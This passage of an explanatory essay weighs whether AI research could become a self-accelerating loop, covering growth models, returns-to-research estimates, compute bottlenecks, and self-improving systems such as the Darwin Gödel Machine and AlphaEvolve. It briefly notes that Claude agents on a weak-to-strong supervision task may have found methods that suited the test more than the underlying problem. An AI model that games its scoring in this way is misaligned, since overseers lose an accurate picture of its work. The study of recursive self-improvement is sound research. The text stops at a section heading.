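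Ord thinks it quite plausible that each round will instead add a roughly constant percentage. An intelligence explosion would then pass through several phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at today's pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and A grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
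4. A approaches a ceiling, growth slows, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

Solomonoff's example with a one-month minimum goes through the middle two phases. Growth accelerates for about four years and then settles at one doubling a month. If no computer could be more than a million times faster than the first, the plateau would begin about a year later, so an explosion could be brief and still increase speed enormously.

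The simplest equation for the approach to a ceiling K is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The second term reduces growth by 1 per cent when A is a hundredth of K, by half when A is half of K, and by all of it when A equals K. Measurements taken only in the early part would look like ordinary exponential growth.

Davidson and Houlden model the ceiling differently, by lowering the returns ratio by a fixed amount with every doubling until it reaches zero. If the ratio starts at 1.5 and the ceiling is thirty doublings away, the ratio falls by 0.05 with each doubling and drops below 1 after ten. Progress accelerates for the first third of the way to the ceiling, then slows. They chose a straight-line decline for convenience and warn that it might be too fast or too slow, but the example shows that a distant ceiling can end the acceleration well before progress reaches it.

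AI could cause upheaval even if progress didn't keep accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Progress would follow a curve of the same shape, but people would have a tenth of the time to react.

### More researchers or better ones?

The most serious gap in these models is that A usually measures efficiency, not intelligence. Doubling A means running twice as many copies of the same researcher. Such a loop could fill data centres with billions of competent AI scientists without producing one cleverer than the first. Ord suggests calling this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion.

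He treats the result as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers who could make themselves more intelligent would presumably do that whenever it worked better. This is reasonable for progress in AI research, but it doesn't follow that the systems would become superhuman at everything else. Unlimited compute might not help much in fields where no program can check the answer, so efficiency could rise enormously while ability in those fields levelled off.

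Davidson and Eth try to include intelligence by converting it into an equivalent number of copies. If a smarter system speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software. This makes the equations usable, but the conversion rate is partly guesswork, and some improvements may have no equivalent in copies. For example, a thousand average mathematicians might never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician could.

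As with chess ratings, whether progress seems to accelerate can depend on the choice of scale. The choice matters less for singular growth, because if A becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average number of tasks a system completes between mistakes is 100 at 99 per cent reliability, 1,000 at 99.9 per cent and infinite at 100 per cent. A graph of this number could become almost vertical even if the system only became very reliable at a fixed set of tasks. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the first mathematical description contained an infinity that turned out to come from the choice of coordinates.

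The models also simplify the research itself. They hold compute constant, although companies would probably keep buying chips. Davidson and Houlden extrapolate smooth trends, so their model leaves out the possibility that a discovery replaces today's methods, or that those methods stop working soon after AI takes over the research. They also assume that nobody pauses to check whether a new system is safe.

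λ and β also need not stay the same for long. Researchers working on a new method may find large improvements easily, then struggle for years, then find another method. The forecasts are very sensitive to such changes. With λ at 0.6, raising β from 0.55 to 0.65 turns a loop that reaches infinity into one that fades.

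## Can better software alone keep the loop going?

If AI systems did all AI research and nobody could get more chips, the loop would have to run on software alone. Whether it sped up would depend on the returns ratio, which has to be above 1, and on how far extra researchers could make up for a fixed supply of compute for experiments. Economists have tried to measure both.

### Measuring the returns to research

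Researchers usually estimate the returns ratio by comparing two growth rates. If efficiency grows at a steady rate while research effort keeps rising, the extra effort must be just offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In Jones's model, the ratio is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, the ratio is 2.

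The best data come from chess. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, put the ratio at 0.825 for Stockfish, a leading chess program, so a loop with those returns would fade. They also found that dividing the two growth rates probably overstates the returns to chess research by a good deal, so other estimates that use this shortcut may be too high as well. For four other kinds of software, they could only narrow the ratio to a wide range.

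In their Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson compared efficiency gains in several fields with the growth in research effort and concluded that the feedback could plausibly outweigh diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden based the central value in their Forethought simulation on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort by the number of published papers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected several of these figures and added a new one, based mainly on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run.

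| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | – | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | – | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solving logic puzzles (SAT) | – | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | – | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
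| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1, partly because researchers usually have only an average rate of progress for a whole field, not a year-by-year record, and partly because they disagree on what counts as research effort. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Language models' training efficiency was then doubling about 1.59 times a year, while OpenAI's staff was doubling 1.23 times and its spending on compute 1.88 times. Dividing the efficiency rate by the staff rate gives a ratio of 1.29, which suggests that the loop would accelerate. But experiments also use compute, which Ho and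 Whitfill guess takes about two-thirds of the research budget. With the two inputs weighted accordingly, research effort doubled 1.66 times a year and the ratio is 0.96, which suggests that the loop would fade.

Both figures also leave out research done elsewhere. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which carry information past a layer of the network and came largely from work on computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would raise the ratio.

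If the true ratio is close to 1, whether it is above or below 1 makes only a modest difference at first. With λ at 0.6, a ratio of 1.07 makes each doubling of efficiency about 3 per cent shorter than the last, and a ratio of 0.93 makes each about 3 per cent longer. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take about nine months at the higher ratio and twelve at the lower. Software would become a thousand times more efficient in either case, unless it reached a ceiling first.

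### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

Most of these estimates measure how much less compute it takes to train a model to a given level, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute it takes to run each worker. Tadepalli therefore gives the most weight to the compute a model needs when running to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After allowing for cheaper hardware, that compute fell about 3.2-fold a year. Combined with three measures of training efficiency, this gives a yearly gain of about 2.5-fold, while staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. From these figures, Tadepalli calculates a ratio of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

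The four measures differ by more than a factor of ten. Using only the fastest would give a ratio of about 1.4, and using only the slowest, 0.1. The slowest may be too strict because it counts only the improvements that help small and large models equally, but nobody knows how much of the rest would remain if compute stopped growing.

Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI does all the research. In this model, AI can do some research tasks and people have to do the others, so a loop needs two kinds of progress:

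- If AI gets cheaper to run but takes on new tasks too slowly, research ends up waiting for people.
- If AI takes on new tasks but doesn't get cheaper to run, the same chips have to cover more and more work.

Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI takes on new tasks using the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software and the rest to compute. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that previously needed people. The returns for this kind of progress come to 3.45, well above the 1 needed to keep the loop going.

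The 60 per cent depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If the calculation includes every task longer than one hour, the figure drops to about 30 per cent and the returns to about 1.4. The returns are still above 1, so the cost of running AI looks like the tighter limit.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and the loop accelerated indefinitely in 49 per cent of them. That figure depends on how one chooses the ranges, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which may be the most important obstacle.

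A month earlier, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, had asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, and reason as follows:

1. Doubling research effort roughly doubles algorithmic efficiency, so the returns ratio is about 1.
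2. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research productivity again, which requires about 15 per cent a point.

Cunningham and colleagues put the observed gain at about 9 per cent per point. They spread the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey over the 16 points the company's models had gained since early 2025. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that each point is becoming more valuable as models take over more of the work. They therefore conclude that better software alone can't keep today's loop going, while Tadepalli finds close to even odds that it could sustain a later one.

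Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about the loop. In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, and growth becomes singular within six years. But they also let discoveries in one sector help the others and let higher output fund more research, so their result doesn't show that software alone would be enough.

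### Can more researchers replace experiments?

A bakery with one oven gains little from hiring a hundred bakers. If AI research is like this, a data centre full of brilliant AI scientists will mostly wait for experiments to finish. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and substitution gets easier as σ rises.

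With equal weights on compute C and research labour L, the standard formula for research output is

F = [½C^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is exactly 1, it becomes the square root of C × L. Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows from 1 to 100 and beyond:

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
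| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | about 30 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | unlimited |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, fixed compute limits research output no matter how many AI researchers are added. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that a lasting explosion is then possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause one.

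The maximum speed-up can still be large. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the case where σ is about 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent labour makes software progress about 30 times as fast. A decade of progress would then take four months. Raising the weight on compute from a half to two-thirds, however, lowers the maximum speed-up to less than eightfold.

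At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but the loop needs higher returns because only part of the research input grows. Ho and Whitfill put labour's share at about a third, so the returns ratio would have to exceed 3 instead of 1. Dividing their estimates for language models by 3, so that they can be compared with the original threshold of 1, lowers the central estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 and leaves the top of the range just above 1. Above σ = 1, researchers can replace experiments so easily that the original threshold applies without this adjustment.

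### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when researchers' pay rises relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu found this pattern and estimated σ at 2.58, which means that a 1 per cent rise in relative pay goes with about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee.

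Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, each of which takes more compute as those models grow. When they measured the number of these experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

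The two estimates differ because, relative to wages, compute became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. As the price of a given calculation fell, the companies bought far more compute per employee, as if they were replacing people with chips. But the largest models grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment still cost more. The companies kept paying for those experiments instead of relying on extra researchers, as if researchers couldn't replace them.

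One result favours the second version. Accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were what mattered. But the second version uses worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and they warn that their estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

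Even the figure of a third is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Because the study also has only 27 yearly observations, it does not come close to measuring σ, though it shows how much depends on it. Tadepalli found no newer estimate of σ.

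### Must the experiments keep growing?

Researchers who expect compute to hold back the loop argue that small experiments cannot replace large ones, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or the reverse. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports, based on research at the University of Chicago, that the algorithmic advances that most improve large models also take the most compute to find and confirm.

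Past progress may also have depended on growing compute in another way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and all the others together only 2.6. If these estimates are right, much of what researchers call algorithmic progress might have brought little benefit without the larger training runs that came with it.

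Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min means the smaller of the two. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further has no effect unless training compute also increases.

They also reply that companies, whose compute was growing rapidly, looked for methods that would exploit it and had little reason to look for algorithms that keep improving at a fixed size. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have strong reason to look for them. This is a fair objection to treating the historical pattern as a law of nature, but nobody yet knows how many such algorithms exist.

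Better researchers might also waste fewer experiments by discarding weak ideas before testing them, stopping failing runs early, and learning to predict a large model's behaviour from small ones. If tests at one-thousandth of full scale were a reliable guide, a laboratory could run a thousand of them with the compute for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind, however large, doesn't change whether the loop explodes. It raises the limit on progress only once, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests to keep removing the bottleneck.

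Efficiency gains could be a more lasting way around limited compute. Eth and Davidson note in the Forethought paper that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs cheaper. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a certain ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. But the same chips can also now train a more capable model, and if useful experiments always require models near the new frontier, the number of useful experiments stays the same. The disagreement is largely about whether AI researchers can still learn what they need from models that are no longer the best.

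The history of AI research gives some support to the view that better software alone can keep the loop going. Compute per researcher has changed enormously since 2014, yet no shortage of compute or researchers has stopped progress. That would be surprising if the two were useful only in fixed proportions. This argument is weaker if the real input is near-frontier experiments, because their number may have changed much less.

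### Limits from data and time

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists data alongside compute as an input whose slow growth could hold software back. Some researchers think data matters more than algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered web text and the expensive examples and tasks that developers use in post-training. They also cite the opposite view, that most algorithmic improvements work by getting more out of the same data, which would make a shortage less likely.

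The loop depends on whether AI can produce the better data. Filtering is probably a one-time gain, because there is a limited amount of bad data to remove. Cunningham and colleagues expect training tasks to be easier to supply, and AI systems can help design them. This should work best where a program can check the answers. For other tasks, a laboratory might have to wait for people or real-world results, however many AI researchers it had.

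The other limit is the months it takes to train a leading model from scratch, which Eth and Davidson treat as a separate obstacle in their Forethought paper. Better software can shorten training, but any efficiency gain used to shorten a run can't also be used to improve the model. If algorithms became four times as efficient, a company with the same chips could halve the length of its next training run and still give the new model twice as much effective compute as the last one. If efficiency only doubled, halving the run would use up the entire gain. Developers can also improve an existing model with further post-training, which takes less time, but at some point they may need a new one.

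Adding researchers cannot remove these delays, because some steps have to follow others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares this to a robot factory that brings in a huge number of engineers. The factory still won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Jones's model leaves out this constraint. Its parameter λ accounts for wasted effort, but adding enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast.

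Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at the same time, which rises as people and AI systems develop better ways to divide and combine the work. What happens depends on how quickly it rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later.
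- If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate.

A historical returns ratio above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion, although a ratio below 1 still rules it out in Trammell's model. Past data are little help in estimating the new limit, because human research teams never grew fast enough to make it the main obstacle. AI researchers might be much easier to coordinate, since copies of one model can share code and results immediately. But copies also tend to share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

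In a METR test from July 2026, described by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on a run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and their returns declined much more slowly. The agents' result is early evidence from a single run, and later models may do better. But if spending more on agents stops producing new ideas this soon, making them cheaper to run will not help much.

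## What have self-improving programs achieved?

Since 2024, researchers have built programs that rewrite parts of themselves and keep the changes that raise a test score. These experiments bear on all four claims: that an agent can design something more capable than itself, that its successor can do the same, that the gains do not dwindle, and that the rounds of improvement come quickly. In every experiment, people held something fixed, usually the model, the test or both, which limits what the results can prove.

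### Programs that rewrite their own scaffold

The scaffold is the quickest part of an AI system to change, because a new version can be tested as soon as it is written. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) let a program read and replace its own code while running, including the code that decided what to replace. The language model inside it, GPT-3.5, stayed the same. The program started with a simple instruction to reason step by step. On each of four standard tests, it made six separate attempts to improve itself, with up to 30 rounds in each, and then answered new questions.

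| Test | Starting method | After self-improvement | With no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.2 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| Mathematics in several languages | 28.0 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
| General knowledge | 65.4 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.2 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

The gains in the last column came mainly from calling stronger models such as GPT-4o. By Yampolskiy's standard, calling them is closer to buying more memory than to engineering a faster type of memory. The middle column is better evidence that a program can produce a more capable version of itself.

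The process was also unreliable. In 100 further trials on the mathematics test, the score dropped at some point in 92 and finished below its starting value in 14. On a number puzzle, the program soon reached a limit when it began with a strong method. It gained more when it began with a weak one, but it never overtook the strongest starting method.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran a longer experiment with a coding agent, which is a model whose scaffold lets it edit and run programs. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine required a proof of every improvement, whereas this one relies on test results. Each round has four steps:

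1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The researchers chose the tests and kept the models fixed. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in Python projects, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The program's improvements included viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

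For comparison, the researchers also had the original agent do all the redesigning, however good its descendants became. The gains then tapered off quickly. This is direct evidence that a successor can be better than its ancestor at making further improvements, at least to a coding scaffold.

The improvements generalised beyond one test. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, and it still had an advantage when the researchers swapped in a different model. But it started from a deliberately basic design and ended roughly level with the best human-built open-source agent, so it may mostly have rediscovered what human engineers already knew. One run took about two weeks, and nobody knows whether the agent would have kept improving in a longer one.

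The experiment also assumes that an agent which is better at fixing bugs is better at redesigning itself. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, drops this assumption. It guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. The Darwin Gödel Machine also couldn't change its rules for choosing parents. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a successor called Hyperagents, in which the agent that makes improvements can itself be edited.

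Whether such a loop works may depend on the model inside it. *Dalek* (2026) summarises an experiment called STOP, in which a program for improving other programs received its own code to improve. Average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. Von Neumann proposed a roughly similar threshold for machines that build machines.

*Dalek* also cites a comparison in which automatic rewriting of scaffolds did not consistently beat the simpler method of giving the model more computation for each task, when both methods had equal feedback and computing budgets. Some of the reported gains may therefore come from extra computation instead of better design.

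Keeping notes doesn't guarantee improvement either. Epoch AI had leading models play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times and encouraged them to write down what they learned. Their scores did not improve and stayed far below an expert human's 20 out of 21 points.

A scaffold loop may level off for reasons other than its fixed model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision can keep accelerating only if the range of changes the agent can make keeps growing. The paper finds that AI coding levels off, both on a benchmark and in production. But the work of human programmers levelled off in the same way before they had AI tools, so we can't identify the cause from the pattern alone.

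### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains Gemini

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has improved code used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on. People supply a problem, a starting program and an automatic way to score solutions. Gemini models then propose changes to the program. AlphaEvolve runs each new version, stores the results and uses the promising ones to prompt further changes.

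Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system of the same name sped up part of Gemini's training. The researchers let it change how a large matrix multiplication, one of the basic calculations in a neural network, is divided into smaller pieces. The calculation stayed the same, so a change could affect its speed but not its correctness. The researchers scored each change by its running time on real chips. AlphaEvolve searched using half of the matrix sizes that engineers had collected, and the researchers tested the result on the other half.

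The new method was on average 23 per cent faster than the one experts had designed, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The search took days, compared with several months for human engineers. This supports the claim that rounds of self-improvement can come quickly, but only for one small part of the process, since Google still has to train the next model.

A 1 per cent saving also creates only a very weak feedback loop. If every later round saved another 1 per cent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. Faster training does not by itself make the next Gemini better at finding such savings, although Google could use the saved compute to train a more capable model.

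AlphaEvolve's mathematical results show more clearly that gains can build on one another. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. It took 15 successive changes to produce the program that found the new method. When the researchers made AlphaEvolve start from the same initial program every time, instead of building on its earlier results, it did much worse.

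Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the AlphaEvolve system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In one case, the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast temporary memory, a task that had previously taken people months.

People still do much of the work of defining success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules needed to steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design a safety monitor that reads a model's internal activity. The monitor closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple design and the best possible performance. Between runs, however, the researchers had to work out why results on new data lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was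 optimising.

### Models trained on their own outputs

Since the weights hold most of a model's abilities, a loop that changes them could in principle go further than one that changes only the scaffold. An early example is STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. A model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, and the developers train it on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeat the process. On a test of common-sense questions, a small model's score rose from 36.6 to 72.5 per cent. Training on the answers alone reached 60 per cent, so the model's own reasoning accounts for only part of the gain.

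The gains from such training often shrink. In a 2024 method called SPIN, a model learns to distinguish human-written answers from its own earlier ones and to write more like the humans. Its average score on six tests started at 58.14 and rose by 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points over four rounds. SPIN has a built-in limit, because the model has nothing left to learn once its answers are indistinguishable from the human ones.

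Other methods let the model write the problems as well. Liu and colleagues describe Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself programming tasks and a computer runs the code to check the solutions. In R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems for another, and the solver learns from its own most common answer, which is treated as correct. As the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third, though the solver still improved overall.

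A worse outcome is model collapse, in which rare material disappears as each model learns from the last one's unfiltered output. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of every thousand, and each model learns from a thousand sentences written by the model before it. The chance that a perfect imitator leaves the fact out of its thousand sentences is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

Once the fact disappears, no later model can learn it. Common material survives, so the models become more uniform before they become obviously bad.

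Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

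Keeping old data turns out to matter a great deal. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed a simple statistical model in which random errors in the data cause the first generation to have an error of E. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error after n generations is n × E. If the new output is added to all the earlier data, the error can never exceed

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64 × E

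Old data prevents runaway decline, but it doesn't make the next model better than the last. Improvement requires new information about which outputs are good. STaR gets this information from known answers, and Absolute Zero gets it from running code. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works in mathematics and programming but degrades in fields without checkable answers. These experiments support the claim that a model can help produce a more capable successor, but they give little reason to think the gains continue for many rounds.

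### AI research with a clear score

A complete loop also needs research, which means choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company gives each new model. Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

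The result shows that successive models got better at an AI research task, which is necessary if each model is to be better than the last at building its successor. It does not show one model improving another, since Anthropic built each new Claude with a great deal of human work. The speed-up also depends on how inefficient the starting code was. AlphaEvolve achieved a 23 per cent speed-up on code that experts had already tuned.

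Anthropic also gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which designed their own experiments and shared their findings, closed 97 per cent.

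The agents worked a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times what two people would work in a week, and used about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells, so the agents may have found methods that suited the test better than the underlying problem.

These experiments measure the final result, but an improvement loop also has to keep going. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking five leading models to improve a much smaller model and its scaffold. Each had 24 hours, four AI chips and $100 to spend on a larger "teacher" model that could produce training examples. The researchers chose the tests and kept the final questions secret. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, the most successful of the five. The last column shows results for a version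 of the small model that had already learned to follow instructions and was given a ready-made scaffold.

| Task | Start (%) | After 24 hours (%) | Ready-made version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | 0.4 | 23.6 | 29.3 |
| Operating a computer by text commands | 2.5 | 24.4 | 46.5 |
| Using everyday apps | 0.0 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| Handling telephone-service problems | 0.6 | 73.9 | 98.9 |
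| Using tools and memory | 1.8 | 25.9 | 26.8 |

The first version an agent tested typically produced about three-quarters of the total gain, and it was the largest single improvement in 25 of the 28 successful runs the researchers examined. In the longest run, which had 16 versions, progress was quick at first, but later only two more versions beat the previous best.

One reason was that improvements interfered with each other. A model trained to work with one scaffold often did badly with another, so each change to the scaffold could undo the benefit of earlier training. The models' judgement also mattered. When training didn't help on one task, GPT-6 Astra dropped it after a single comparison, while Qwen3.8-max gathered more data and trained again.

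CoEvoBench is only weak evidence against the claim that gains hold up from round to round. The large model doing the research did not improve during the 24 hours, and the small model never took over from it. Most people would expect diminishing returns when the model doing the research stays the same. The results might be different if each improved model did the next round of research.

A clear score also doesn't guarantee new ideas. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set to work on training code. In about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. By comparison, a single human invention called Muon cut training time by 21 per cent in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

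Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several models the same kind of speedrun task without internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the rest, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. On Vals AI's *RSI Index*, the best model spent a day designing a text compression program that came within 1 per cent of a strong human-made one. These results show that agents can get close to good human work on such tasks, but not that they can surpass it.

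### AI research without one

Most research has no scoring program, so the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer and whether the current approach is still worth pursuing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether agents can do this by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results.

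The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In AI as Normal Technology, the researchers write that the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When criticized, the agents added caveats to their existing findings. A repeat with a different model and scaffold produced the same failures.

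Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have been harsher because they knew they were judging AI work. But a similar experiment also had mostly poor results. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a group of agents attempt four machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper accepted by an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors.

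Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement on individual decisions. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only what had happened before that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

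Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, and nobody measured how often Claude would have gone wrong when they chose well. These figures therefore do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The increase over five months is more informative, but with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. The judge was also a Claude model and might rate suggestions that resemble its own more highly.

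The difference between scored and open-ended research matters when each AI system builds the next, because the tests have to change along the way. A model that has mastered one set of problems needs harder ones, and someone has to check that these still measure useful abilities. In the experiments so far, people did most of that work. Anthropic argues that this might not slow progress much, since most advances in AI come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. It also suggests that research judgement might be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. If it is not, AI systems could run experiments ever faster and still need people to choose which are worth running.

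## Is AI already speeding up the making of AI?

Experiments with self-improving programs leave out most of what an AI company does. The company also hires people, buys chips and waits months for training runs, so an agent could be excellent at speeding up code and still have little effect on when the next model arrives. Evidence about the whole process has to come from inside the companies, which publish only some of it.

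### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

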